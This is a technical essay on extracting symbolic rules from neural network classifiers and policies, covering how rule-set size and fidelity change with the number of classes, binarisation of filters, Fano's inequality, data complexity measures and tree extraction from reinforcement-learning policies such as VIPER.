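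For a problem with ten classes, a method can build one tree for all of them, one rule set for each class, or one rule set for each pair of classes. The choice affects the number of rules and determines what happens when rules disagree.

With two classes, the rules need not conflict. Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, train a small network that converts directly into rules for one class, such as "low risk of heart disease". Anyone who satisfies at least one rule gets that label, and everyone else gets the other. This doesn't work with three or more classes, because an input that satisfies no rule could belong to any of the remaining classes.

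A single decision tree for ten classes has at least ten rules, with 34 conditions if every path is written out. Its rules never conflict, because each input follows exactly one path.

To get one rule set per class, a learner looks for rules that separate each class from all the others. Ten classes then need ten rule sets and at least ten rules. An input may satisfy rules for several classes, or for none. To extend their network to more classes, Qiao and colleagues suggest a tie-breaking function for the first case and a default class for the second, but they did not test this. Other methods rank the rules by accuracy and follow the most accurate one, or average the probabilities the rules give.

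RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995, avoids conflicts by putting the classes in order. With ten classes, it separates the first from the other nine, then the second from the remaining eight, and so on. This produces nine rule sets that are read in order like a rule list, with the last class as the default.

Yang and van Leeuwen object that ranking the rules also introduces an order, though a less visible one. A rule then applies only if no higher-ranked rule does, and the printed rules may not show which rules rank higher. TURS instead gives no rule priority over another. Suppose one rule gives flights in winter snow a 72% chance of delay and another gives evening flights from large airports a 35% chance. For a flight that fits both rules, TURS estimates the chance of delay as the share of delayed flights among all training flights that fit either rule.

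This works best if overlapping rules agree, and in Yang and van Leeuwen's tests they mostly did. Picking one of the applicable rules at random changed a standard score for how well the predictions separate the classes by less than 0.01, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation).

With one rule set per pair of classes, ten classes require 45 rule sets. Each rule set needs at least one rule for one of its two classes and can use the other as its default. To classify an example, each rule set votes for one of its two classes, and the class with the most votes wins. Fürnkranz breaks ties in favour of the class that is more common in the training data.

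When the input is a bedroom, only nine of the 45 rule sets compare bedrooms with another class. The other 36 choose between two wrong classes, so they always vote for a wrong one. If all nine vote for "bedroom", those 36 votes cannot change the result, because every other class has lost its comparison with bedrooms and can have at most eight votes.

| Form, for ten classes | Rule sets | Fewest rules, not counting defaults | Fewest conditions | If rules disagree |
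|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | 1 | 10 | 34 | Cannot happen |
| One rule set per class | 10 | 10 | 10 | Rank the rules, average them or break the tie |
| One per class, in a fixed order | 9 | 9 | 9 | The earlier class wins |
| One rule set per pair | 45 | 45 | 45 | Most votes wins |

The pairwise form can need fewer conditions than rules for each class, although it looks the most wasteful in the table. Suppose there are ten classes, every class borders every other, and each boundary takes one condition. Pairwise rules then need 45 conditions, while rules for each class need 90 because they include every boundary twice, once from each side.

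Pairwise rules can also be more accurate. When Fürnkranz tested them with RIPPER on 20 data sets with at least four classes, the average error fell from 21.9% to 18.5%. On a data set of the 26 letters, it fell from 15.8% to 7.9%. He trained two rule sets for each pair so that each class served once as the default, which makes 650 rule sets for the letters. He argues that each rule set remains meaningful because it separates just two classes. That is true of a single rule set, but he did not measure the combined size of the rules or test them with readers.

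In the smallest case, a reader can see why a tree predicted "bedroom" by following one path of three or four conditions. With pairwise rules, the reader must check at least the nine comparisons that involve bedrooms.

### How far real rule sets exceed the minimum

The minimum is only a lower bound, and extractors rarely produce rule sets close to it. For three classes, the smallest tree written out as rules has five conditions. The smallest of ERIC's rule sets for three road scenes had 25 rules and 127 conditions, about 25 times the minimum number of conditions.

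Yang and van Leeuwen's results also allow a rough check of how the number of rules grows with the number of classes. They used a data set of handwritten digits with ten classes and another, pendigits-2, that appears to be a two-class version of it. All their methods learn rules from data rather than from a network, but pedagogical extraction is much the same task with labels that come from the network.

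| Method | Form | Conditions, two classes | Conditions, ten classes | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | tree | 48 | 1,275 | 26-fold |
| CART | tree | 67 | 1,690 | 25-fold |
| RIPPER | one rule set per class, in order | 13 | 261 | 21-fold |
| CN2 | one rule set per class | 24 | 437 | 18-fold |
| CLASSY | rule list | 10 | 142 | 15-fold |
| TURS | unordered rules | 11 | 151 | 13-fold |

With ten classes, the trees were 37 and 50 times as large as the smallest possible tree. The CLASSY list was about 16 times as long as the shortest possible list. The minimum possible size therefore doesn't predict how large a rule set will be.

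It predicts growth better. From two classes to ten, the minimum rises 9-fold for a list and 17-fold for a tree, while the number of pairs of classes rises 45-fold. The growth for all six methods in the table falls between 9-fold and 45-fold. However, the two-class version is unusually easy because one class makes up only 2.3% of the examples, so the methods' growth figures are probably too high.

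Two other methods in the same experiment do not fit this pattern. The number of conditions DRS used grew only fourfold, but it started at 137 for two classes, far more than the other methods needed. IDS stayed at about 14 conditions, but with ten classes it did barely better than guessing.

The number of classes predicts very little about the size of a rule set across unrelated problems. TURS needed 154 conditions for a two-class problem with telescope data, slightly more than for the ten-class digits problem.

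Many of the extra rules probably come from variation within a class, such as the digit 7 written with or without a bar. Slanted or curved boundaries and redundant tests in tree paths add more conditions.

Counting only conditions also understates the size of a TURS rule set, because each rule ends in a probability for every class. With ten classes, TURS must estimate nine probabilities per rule, and the tenth follows from the others. The 33 rules for the digits and their default contain about 300 estimated probabilities, twice the number of conditions. TURS applies a penalty for these probabilities when testing whether to add a rule. By Yang and van Leeuwen's formula, this penalty is about nine times as large with ten classes as with two. A method like this may therefore produce fewer rules as classes are added, and lose some accuracy as a result.

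The minimum number of conditions matters most when there are many classes or the rules are already compact. For ten rooms, the Elite BackProp lists averaged 65 conditions, while the minimum without a default is ten, so better predicates or a better learner could in principle remove most of the conditions. For 43 signs, at least 43 of the 99 conditions are unavoidable in a list that can output every sign. For 1,000 classes, even a perfect list with a default needs 999 conditions if it must be able to output every class.

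## Why the rules match the network less often

A long rule set can still match the network on every input, but in the room experiments fidelity fell as the lists grew, from 0.93 with two rooms to 0.49 with ten, even with Elite BackProp. Padalkar and colleagues blame binarisation, which turns each filter's response into true or false. A team that extracted rules for the 26 letters of the alphabet instead blames a shortage of examples for each rule.

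### What a threshold throws away

As in the nine-rule list, NeSyFOLD counts a filter as active on an image if the filter's strength is greater than a threshold of 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation. The strength is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the filter's grid. The threshold formula ignores the class labels, so the threshold may not fall between two classes. Suppose a filter has a strength of 0.1 on desert roads, 0.5 on highways and 0.9 on streets, and the three classes are equally common. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the threshold is 0.53, so the filter is active only on streets. A threshold of 0.3 would separate desert roads from the other two, but no single threshold can separate all three classes.

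The layers that the rules replace do not have this limit. Suppose they give desert roads a score of 0.6 − 2a, highways a score of 0 and streets a score of 2a − 1.4, where a is the strength of the filter's activation. Desert roads have the highest score at a strength of 0.1, and streets have the highest at 0.9. At 0.5, desert roads and streets both score −0.4, so highways have the highest score. One filter can therefore distinguish all three classes, and with suitable scores it could distinguish any number, but after binarisation it can only divide them into two groups.

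With two classes, at strengths of 0.1 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.58 and the predicate still separates them. But the predicate can fail even with two classes. At strengths of 0.4 and 0.6, the threshold is 0.37, so the filter counts as active on every image and the predicate can't tell the classes apart. ERIC uses the mean as its threshold, which would separate them.

NeSyFOLD's formula for setting a filter's threshold can also become less reliable as classes are added. Consider a filter with a strength of 0.9 on one class and 0.1 on all the others. Its threshold is 0.58 with two equally common classes, 0.28 with ten and 0.16 with 43. With 43 classes, a small fluctuation on an image of the wrong class is enough to switch the filter on.

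Padalkar and colleagues attribute the fall in fidelity to the network needing more filters to represent more classes, so that binarisation discards more information. The lists did use more filters as rooms were added, but the number of filters cannot be the whole explanation. With Elite BackProp, the lists for 43 signs used more filters than those for ten rooms but matched the network far more often. Fidelity depends more on how well the true or false values still predict the network's label.

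### How much disagreement lost information forces

Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of k equally common labels takes log₂ k bits. If the predicates carry I bits about the network's label, log₂ k − I bits are missing.

Fano's inequality, a standard theorem, converts missing information into a minimum rate of disagreement. Suppose someone knows the label that the rules give and wants to work out the network's label. They first need to know whether the two labels match. If the labels differ on a share e of inputs, this takes an average of

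h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits, which is never more than 1. When the labels differ, they also need to know which of the other k − 1 labels the network gave, which takes at most log₂(k − 1) bits. The missing information cannot exceed the total:

log₂ k − I ≤ h(e) + e log₂(k − 1).

Replacing h(e) with 1 and k − 1 with k gives a slightly weaker bound that is easier to calculate:

e ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ k.

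The table applies both forms to predicates that can carry at most 1.5 bits about the label.

| Classes | Bits needed | Bits missing | Least disagreement, simple form | Least disagreement, full form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | none | none |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.08 | none | 1% |
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.82 | none | 13% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 1.82 | 25% | 30% |
| 43 | 5.43 | 3.93 | 54% | 54% |

Predicates that are good enough for two classes can therefore leave the rules unable to match the network on more than half of all inputs when there are 43 classes. No rule learner using these predicates can do better, no matter how long its rules are or how many examples it has.

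However, the table keeps the information at 1.5 bits as classes are added, while in practice a rule set can use more predicates, and m predicates can carry up to m bits. Four perfect predicates are enough to give ten classes different combinations, and the Elite BackProp lists for ten rooms used 36. The bound therefore matters only if the predicates are redundant or noisy. Two bed filters that always switch on together carry no more information than one. A predicate that tests whether an image shows one of five given rooms, and is wrong on 20% of images, carries only 0.28 bits. If such predicates make their errors independently, it takes at least 12 of them to identify one of ten rooms.

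Fano's inequality also gives the minimum information that the predicates must carry for the rules to match the network at a given rate. If the rules match the network on 85% of images of 43 signs, the predicates would have to carry at least 4 bits about the network's label if all signs were equally common. Because they are not, the minimum is somewhat lower, but it is probably still more than the 3.32 bits needed to distinguish ten rooms. Binarised filters can therefore carry enough information for ten classes.

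For the ten rooms, a fidelity of 0.49 only shows that the filters carried at least 0.7 bits of information. They may have carried much more that the rule learner failed to use. Training an unrestricted classifier on the same true or false values could test this. If it matched the network much better than the rules did, the low fidelity would be due to the rule learner rather than the thresholds. Padalkar and colleagues do not report such a test.

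### Training filters to switch cleanly

If binarisation causes the mismatch, fidelity should rise when training makes the filters easier to binarise. *Elite BackProp* (Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, 2021) introduced the training method that the room experiments later used. The method keeps a running total of each filter's response to each class, and the K filters with the highest totals form that class's elite. For each image of a class, it penalises every filter outside the elite in proportion to the filter's response, with the heaviest penalties for filters that narrowly missed the elite.

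Kasioumis and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of road scene and six kinds of animal, using VGG16 and decision trees built on the binarised filters. They compared it with ordinary training and with several other ways of reducing activity. One of these, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the strongest responses in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Another, EASR, penalises filters whose average activity differs from a low target.

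| Training | 3 road scenes: fidelity | 3 road scenes: filters used | 6 animals: fidelity | 6 animals: filters used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 44 | 58% | 54 |
| EASR | 84% | 19 | 59% | 42 |
| k-winners-take-all | 86% | 31 | 71% | 48 |
| Elite BackProp | 90% | 12 | 73% | 26 |

Elite BackProp raised fidelity by 8 points with three classes and 15 with six, as one would expect if binarisation lowers fidelity more when there are more classes. The networks trained with it were about 89% accurate on both problems, so the lower fidelity on the six-class animal problem did not come from a less accurate network. However, the animal problem had only a third as many training images for twice as many classes.

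The comparison also suggests that the number of filters does not explain fidelity. On the animals, k-winners-take-all came within two points of Elite BackProp's fidelity, although its trees used almost twice as many filters. EASR used fewer filters than k-winners-take-all, but its fidelity was barely higher than that of ordinary training.

Elite BackProp keeps the strengths of most filters low, but it does not push them clearly above or below the thresholds. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a training loss that does. The method assigns K filters to each class. On each image, it subtracts each filter's threshold from its strength and passes the result through a sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes this value towards 1 for the filters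 assigned to the image's class and towards 0 for all the others. After training, the method rounds the value to get true or false.

Of the five versions they tried, the best assigned filters to classes at random before training. It did better than choosing the filters that already responded most strongly to each class. Compared with Elite BackProp, it raised the rules' average accuracy over seven problems from 78% to 87% and cut average size by 53%. The networks averaged 90%, so the rules came within three points of them. These are the results for the rooms and signs:

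| Problem | Network accuracy, new loss | Rule accuracy, Elite BackProp | Rule accuracy, new loss | Fidelity, Elite BackProp | Fidelity, new loss | Size, Elite BackProp | Size, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97% | 92% | 98% | 93% | 98% | 12 | 5 |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 86% | 95% | 87% | 95% | 16 | 7 |
| 5 rooms | 85% | 67% | 75% | 70% | 75% | 30 | 8 |
| 10 rooms | 69% | 44% | 61% | 49% | 63% | 65 | 29 |
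| 43 signs | 98% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 95% | 99 | 43 |

The average gap of three points is a poor guide to problems with more classes. Four of the seven problems had two or three classes, and on those the rules were slightly more accurate than the network. On the other three, the rules were less accurate than the network, by 10 points with five rooms, 8 with ten rooms and 3 with the signs.

Fidelity improved most with ten rooms, by 14 points, which supports the binarisation explanation. But even after this training, it fell from 98% with two rooms to 63% with ten. Either binarising the filters still loses too much information, or much of the remaining mismatch has another cause.

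The new loss may not account for the whole improvement. The Elite BackProp figures match those from 2023, when the rule learner used looser ratios for five and ten rooms and a tenth of the training images for ten rooms. For the new loss, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues used a ratio of 0.8 throughout and all the training images. They also trained the networks with a learning rate ten times as high.

One of the unsuccessful versions gives clearer evidence that binarisation matters more with many classes. This version applied the sigmoid without first subtracting the threshold. Because a filter's strength is never negative, the sigmoid then never falls below 0.5, and nearly any response counts as active after rounding. The network was still about equally accurate on both tasks, at 96% on two rooms and 94% on the signs. The rules, however, were 94% accurate on two rooms but only 17% on the signs.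 The rule lists for the signs averaged six conditions, enough to output at most about seven of the 43 labels.

### Rules for a vision transformer

Vision transformers have no filters of this kind. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, exchanges information between them and collects the result in a summary vector. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) replaced the classifier normally applied to this vector with a layer of 128 units. They trained the units to respond similarly to images of the same class and differently to images of other classes. Two further penalties kept most units inactive and pushed every output towards 0 or 1. The rule learner from NeSyFOLD then built a list of rules from the rounded outputs.

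| Problem | Ordinary transformer's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 99% | 100% | 2 |
| 3 rooms | 98% | 99% | 3 |
| 5 rooms | 90% | 98% | 5 |
| 10 rooms | 76% | 94% | 14 |
| 43 signs | 99% | 98% | 51 |

The rules' accuracy hardly fell as rooms were added, and the lists stayed close to the minimum size. But Padalkar and Gupta do not report fidelity, and there is no obvious network to compare the rules with. They trained the ordinary transformer separately, and the modified one uses the rules as its only classifier, so the rules do not have to match another classifier's output.

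The comparison with the ordinary transformer is also weaker than it looks, because the two models were trained differently. According to the appendix of Padalkar and Gupta's preprint, they trained the baseline with the standard cross-entropy loss and the same learning rate on every problem. They trained the rule-based model with a different objective. Its learning rate matched the baseline's on the rooms, but for the signs they raised it tenfold and changed the weights of the model's losses. The 18-point gain on ten rooms may therefore come from the training objective rather than the rules. For a fairer baseline, they could train the same 128 units with the same losses and then add an ordinary classifier. The 94% accuracy is also surprisingly high, since ordinary training on the same photographs gave 70% with VGG16 and 76% with a transformer, so the result needs independent replication.

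The preprint also prints a 14-condition list for the ten rooms. Two of its predicates are named "bed1" and "bed2". If only bed1 is active, the label is bedroom. If both are active and no rule in between applies, the label is home office. If only bed2 is active, the label can be waiting room. Despite their names, the two units seem to work as a code for three kinds of room. Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that the automatic names can mislead, because units in a transformer often respond to several things. Of the three units they examined for the three-room problem, only one responded consistently to a single recognisable object.

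### When a predicate is only another name for the class

The new loss for convolutional networks produced an average of 43 conditions for 43 signs, or one per sign. A typical rule might be "if filter 17 is active, the label is stop sign". If filter 17 responds only to stop signs, this rule is short and accurate but explains very little, because it doesn't show how the filter recognises a stop sign.

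In the extreme case, the predicates would be the network's own scores. One rule per class, such as "If the bedroom score is the highest, the label is bedroom," would match the network perfectly for any number of classes. But the reader would learn nothing new from these rules, so a small rule set can have high fidelity without explaining the network's decisions.

The random assignment of filters makes this a real concern. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 filters, and Padalkar, Lee and colleagues assigned 20 to each sign. If they drew each set independently, a filter assigned to one sign had a 19% chance of belonging to no other. Each sign would have nearly four filters to itself on average, so the rule learner could usually find one that stood for only that sign.

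Another version trained the filters with only the new loss and left the network's own classifier untrained. On ten classes of room, this classifier was 10% accurate, no better than guessing, while the rules were 48% accurate. The rules matched the network's predictions on only 7% of images because they described a second classifier, which formed inside the network when the filters were trained to signal the classes.

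Padalkar, Lee and colleagues show that class-specific filters can respond to recognisable objects. In the three-room problem, the main bathroom filter responded to toilets and sinks, the bedroom filter to beds, and the kitchen filter to stoves and cabinets. The rules can therefore at least direct a reader to the few filters worth inspecting. But this evidence covers only one filter per class and the three images that activated it most, so it does not show what else might activate it. The explanation also comes mainly from the pictures, since the rule only identifies which filter to look at.

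Kasioumis and colleagues suggest sharing filters between classes as a better answer. They prefer a single tree filter to a separate one for each class because trees appear in all three kinds of road scene in their experiment. The reader can then learn more from a rule such as "if trees are visible and no buildings are visible, the label is forest road" than from the label alone. Their Elite BackProp trees had 36 rules but used only 12 filters, so many rules must have shared filters. But shared predicates need to be combined, which makes the rules longer.

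### Fewer examples for each rule

Even with perfect predicates, a rule learner needs examples to find the right combinations of them. If the training set stays the same size, adding classes leaves fewer examples for each class, and those are split further among the class's rules.

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) uses this to explain why its method, ECLAIRE, did poorly on letters. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE uses C5.0, a decision-tree learner, to find rules that predict the network's label from the layer's activations. For each of these rules, C5.0 then learns new rules that predict from the original inputs whether the "if" part is true. The new rules that predict it is true take the label of the rule they came from. The final rules from all the layers vote on the label.

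The letter data contain 20,000 examples, each with 16 measurements of a printed capital letter. The network classified 95% of test letters correctly. The table compares ECLAIRE with C5.0 trained on the true labels, C5.0 trained on the network's labels, and two older decompositional methods, DeepRED and REM-D.

| Method | Accuracy | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0, true labels | 63.1% | not applicable | 469 | 7.5 |
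| C5.0, network's labels | 60.8% | 60.3% | 468 | 7.5 |
| DeepRED | 4.1% | 4.1% | 16,203 | 10.1 |
| REM-D | 4.2% | 4.0% | 13,144 | 10.1 |
| ECLAIRE | 55.7% | 55.7% | 1,219 | 5.4 |
| ECLAIRE with inputs added | 64.9% | 64.7% | 1,842 | 6.1 |

On the five two-class problems in the same paper, ECLAIRE's fidelity ranged from 87% to 95%. One of these problems used telescope data with 19,020 examples, almost as many as the letters data set. The network was only 86% accurate on the telescope data, but the rules matched it on 87% of test cases. The low fidelity on letters therefore did not come from a weak network or a small data set overall.

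Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think the problem arises when ECLAIRE translates the hidden-layer rules into rules about inputs. With more classes, fewer examples satisfy each hidden-layer rule, so C5.0 has to learn from few "yes" examples and many "no" examples. Each training run had 16,000 examples, or about 615 per letter. If a hidden layer had ten rules per letter, each rule would cover about 60 examples, or 0.4% of the total, and a tree that always predicted "no" would be right 99.6% of the time. With two classes and ten rules per class, each rule would cover about 800 examples, or 5%.

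This may explain why ECLAIRE did worse than C5.0 trained directly on the network's labels, but the difference was less than five points. C5.0 did not have to translate any hidden-layer rules, and its predictions still differed from the network's on about 40% of letters, so most of the mismatch must have another cause.

The number of classes alone is unlikely to be the cause. RIPPER classified about 84% of letters correctly in Fürnkranz's experiments, which appear to use the same data. C5.0 may have done worse because of its settings, which included a step that discards input measurements estimated to be unhelpful.

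DeepRED and REM-D did barely better than guessing, which would be right 3.8% of the time. To finish within six hours, they needed a setting that stopped C5.0 from splitting any group smaller than 30% of the training set. Each letter makes up only about 4% of the data, so this setting made the letters very hard to separate. The poor results therefore reflect how long these methods take to run more than the effect of scarce examples.

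In a separate test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that halving the training set lowered fidelity by no more than half a percentage point. If scarce examples were the main problem on the letters data set, halving it should lower fidelity by much more.

A shortage of examples also cannot explain why fidelity fell between two rooms and five, because each added room came with 4,000 training photographs. A shortage may have contributed at ten rooms, where the rule learner received only about 400 photographs per room. Even with 4,000 per room, though, each room's share of the training set shrinks as rooms are added.

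### Making up more examples

When examples are scarce, rule extraction can create as many new inputs as it needs and use the network to label them, which ordinary learning from data cannot do. TREPAN does this to have at least 1,000 examples whenever it chooses a test, however deep in the tree. A version of ECLAIRE could do something similar, since running a made-up input through the network also shows whether each hidden-layer rule applies to it.

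This works only if the made-up inputs resemble real ones. If a program chose each of the 16 letter measurements separately, many combinations would not correspond to any letter. The network would label them anyway, and the tree might use many of its splits to match the network on inputs that never occur. The problem is worse with photographs, because randomly chosen pixels almost never form a picture of a room.

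Rare cases also remain difficult. If only one made-up input in 1,000 satisfies a hidden-layer rule, 1,000 inputs contain one positive example on average. To find more, the program would have to search for such inputs instead of sampling at random.

The rule learner also cannot make up combinations of active and inactive filters, because the network's later layers need the full grid of numbers from each filter, and many grids give the same true or false value. One combination could therefore correspond to several labels. New photographs would avoid this problem, but they could not restore information lost to a threshold. In the earlier example, the filter is inactive on both desert roads and highways, so more photographs of either would not help the rules tell them apart.

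## Task difficulty that the number of classes does not measure

Going from two rooms to ten changed more than the number of classes, since the classes also overlapped more and the rules used more filters. At least four properties of a task can make its rule set longer:

- the number of classes
- the variety within each class, or how many distinct scenarios share a label
- the overlap between classes, or how closely inputs with different labels resemble each other
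- the number of relevant inputs, or those that can change the label

These usually rise together in real data. Two imaginary tasks with ten switches show what happens when they don't.

### Odd or even, with ten switches

Suppose a network receives the states of ten on/off switches and must decide whether an odd or even number of them are on. The task has two classes and 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible inputs, half of them in each class.

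Every rule for "odd" needs a condition for each of the ten switches. If a rule left out a switch, it would still apply after that switch was flipped and the pattern became even. Each rule therefore covers exactly one pattern. With "even" as the default, an unordered rule set needs 512 rules of ten conditions each, or 5,120 conditions in total.

Now suppose the network must name the exact pattern, which makes 1,024 classes. If each rule assigns one label, this takes 1,024 rules and 10,240 conditions. The odd-or-even task needs the same number of each if "even" gets its own rules instead of being the default. Going from 1,024 classes to two then doesn't reduce the number of rules or conditions, because the rules still have to separate each pattern from those that differ from it by one switch.

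But rules could also report each switch separately, as in "if switch 1 is on, report switch 1 as on". If the default for each switch is "off", ten rules with one condition each can identify all 1,024 patterns.

A large number of classes is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large rule set, but both points depend on the form of the rules. The odd-or-even task needs 512 rules only if each condition tests a single switch. TREPAN can also test how many switches are on, and a rule list with such tests needs only ten rules: "if at least ten switches are on, even", then "if at least nine are on, odd", and so on down to one, with "even" as the default.

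Intermediate predicates, like the exception ab1 in the nine-rule list, also reduce the number of conditions. Let p₂ be true if exactly one of the first two switches is on, which takes two rules of two conditions each. Let p₃ be true if exactly one of p₂ and "switch 3 is on" is true. The remaining predicates follow the same pattern up to p₁₀, which is true if the number of switches that are on is odd. The nine predicates take 36 conditions in total, instead of 5,120 without them.

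The ten rules for naming patterns work only if each rule can supply part of a label. If each rule must assign a whole label, as the minimum of k − 1 conditions assumes, a task with many classes does need a large rule set.

### Several kinds of street

The odd patterns are an extreme case of variety within a class, because no two of them can share a rule. Classes of photographs are less extreme, but one label can still cover several kinds of scene. Townsend and colleagues looked at the ten training photographs that most strongly activated each filter in the network that distinguished desert roads, forest roads and streets. One filter responded mostly to streets with cars, another to streets with crowds and a third to walls with little in front of them. Desert roads also had separate filters for cliffs or mountains, bends and patches of grass. The forest filters were harder to tell apart, although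 one seemed to respond to tree trunks and another to treetops.

The training labels did not distinguish these kinds of street or desert road. But a rule that requires a crowd does not cover empty streets, so the label "street" needs at least one more rule. Besides the rule for people and no grass, the published rules include a five-condition rule that assigns "street" if three other filters are active and the filters for crowds and grass are both inactive.

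Variety within a class adds rules only if no single predicate covers the whole class. If one filter responded to every kind of street, one rule would be enough. Class-specific training encourages such filters, which handle the variety inside the network, where the rules don't show it.

Low variety within each class may also be why rules for 43 traffic signs matched the network more often than rules for ten rooms. All stop signs share a design, while bedrooms have no standard layout. To test this, researchers could keep the photographs of the ten rooms but merge the labels into "room in a home" and "room elsewhere", then train a new network and extract its rules. If the list of rules were nearly as long as before, that would suggest that the variety of scenes matters more than the number of labels.

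### Measures of data complexity

In 2002, Ho and Basu proposed ways to measure the difficulty of a classification task. *How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018) recounts that they traced difficulty to three sources: ambiguity, where the inputs do not contain enough information to tell the classes apart; few examples relative to the number of inputs; and a complex boundary between the classes.

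One of their measures is the share of examples whose nearest neighbour belongs to another class. If each switch pattern occurs once, this share is 100% for the odd-or-even task, because flipping any one switch changes the label. Another measure is how well the best single input separates the classes. It is zero here, since every switch is on in half the odd patterns and half the even ones. The task is therefore very hard by both measures, although it has only two classes.

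*How Complex is your classification problem?* also links the complexity of the boundary to the size of the smallest description of the classes, which in theory could be the length of the shortest program that assigns the labels. This size predicts the size of a rule set only if the description has to use the same kinds of condition as the rules. For example, a very short program can tell whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even, but rules that test single switches can need thousands of conditions to do the same.

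### Exact trees from small networks

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, extracted rules for 20 tasks and related the size of the rules to the complexity of the data. One of their methods, EC-DT, converts a network of ReLU units into a decision tree with 100% fidelity. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

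The tree tests in turn whether each hidden unit's sum is positive. Once it is known which units are on, each network output is a weighted sum of the original inputs. Each leaf contains these sums, which determine the label.

Nguyen and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of five units each, which allow at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of unit states. The method removes combinations that are impossible, such as one of the four in a small example that decides whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Adding classes does not change the maximum number of combinations and only adds sums to the leaves.

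For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues trained C5 trees, which test one input at a time, to reproduce the networks' labels. The table gives rounded averages for eight of the tasks.

| Task | Classes | C5: rules | C5: fidelity | Exact tree: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a room occupied? | 2 | 2.5 | 100% | 14 |
| Is a point inside a curve? | 2 | 39 | 97% | 13 |
| Is a patch of colour human skin? | 2 | 48 | 92% | 29 |
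| Did a collision produce a Higgs boson? | 2 | 86 | 85% | 110 |
| Which room is a phone in? | 4 | 14 | 99% | 15 |
| Which way should a sheepdog move to collect sheep? | 4 | 791 | 94% | 232 |
| Which way should a sheepdog move to drive sheep? | 4 | 1,098 | 93% | 282 |
| What does part of an outdoor image show? | 7 | 24 | 100% | 38 |

The number of classes is a poor guide to the number of rules. The seven-class task needed fewer C5 rules than three of the two-class tasks, and the four-class tasks needed anywhere from 14 to 1,098 rules.

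The curve task isolates the effect of the boundary. It has two inputs, and the label depends on whether x₁² + x₂² is at least 5. Neither class has separate sub-kinds, and no point is ambiguous. C5 still needed 39 rules, because a tree that tests one input at a time has to approximate the curve with many small steps. Nguyen and colleagues also drew all the points from near the curve, so coarse steps would have misclassified a larger share of them.

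The exact trees have fewer rules than the C5 trees on only four of the 20 tasks (the curve, skin and the two sheepdog tasks), and each exact rule is much harder to read. One C5 rule labels a colour as skin if its blue value is above 92, its green value is at most 157 and its red value is above 231. An exact rule for the same task has eleven conditions, such as "−0.47 × blue + 1.51 × green + 0.04 × red is greater than −5.23".

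Nguyen and colleagues attribute differences in the size of the C5 trees to how the classes are distributed. They plotted several data sets along the two directions in which the data varied most. The classes in the occupancy data looked easy to separate with a straight line, while the skin classes overlapped. This fits the rule counts, which were 2.5 for occupancy and 48 for skin. But they judged the overlap by eye, and classes that are separate in the full data can overlap in a two-dimensional plot. Ho and Basu's measures would have been a firmer test.

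### Networks that choose actions

The sheepdog networks are policies, which means they take a description of the current situation and output an action. The actions serve as the classes. The number of actions can stay small even when a policy has to handle many situations.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for extracting decision trees from policies that builds on an older method, DAGGER. Both methods let the current tree act, record the action the network would have chosen in each situation, and train a new tree on all the situations collected so far. The tree has to act for itself because its mistakes can lead to situations the network would never have reached.

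VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a bad action is costly. The weight is

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the future reward in situation s if the network keeps choosing the actions, and Q(s, a) is the future reward if action a comes first and the network takes over afterwards. The minimum is over all the actions. In the game Pong, for example, the weight should be high when the ball is about to pass the paddle and low when the player has plenty of time to recover from a mistake.

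| Task | Actions | Nodes in tree | Leaves | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 2 | 3 | 2 | perfect score |
| Simplified Pong | 3 | 31 | 16 | perfect score |
| Atari Pong | 3 | 769 | 385 | perfect score |
| Make a simulated half-cheetah run | continuous forces | 9,757 | 4,879 | 96% of the network's reward |

Atari Pong and a simplified version of it both have three actions, but the tree for Atari Pong has about 25 times as many nodes. The simplified game replaces the opponent with a wall, so the player only has to keep the ball in play. The two games have a similar number of inputs, with five for the simplified game and seven for Atari Pong.

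The number of actions depends on how researchers set up a game. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) lists six actions for Pong and four for Breakout, although its version of Breakout has 452 inputs and its version of Pong has 20.

A tree's size also depends on how well it has to perform. On Atari Pong, VIPER used 127 nodes to score 20 and 769 to reach the maximum of 21. DAGGER used 7,967 nodes to reach the maximum. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Trees of these sizes were therefore sufficient, but the task may not require trees this large.

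A tree can also score highly without high fidelity, because it can play perfectly while choosing different actions from the network wherever the choice makes little difference. VIPER's weights make this more likely, which keeps the trees small but makes them less complete descriptions of the network.

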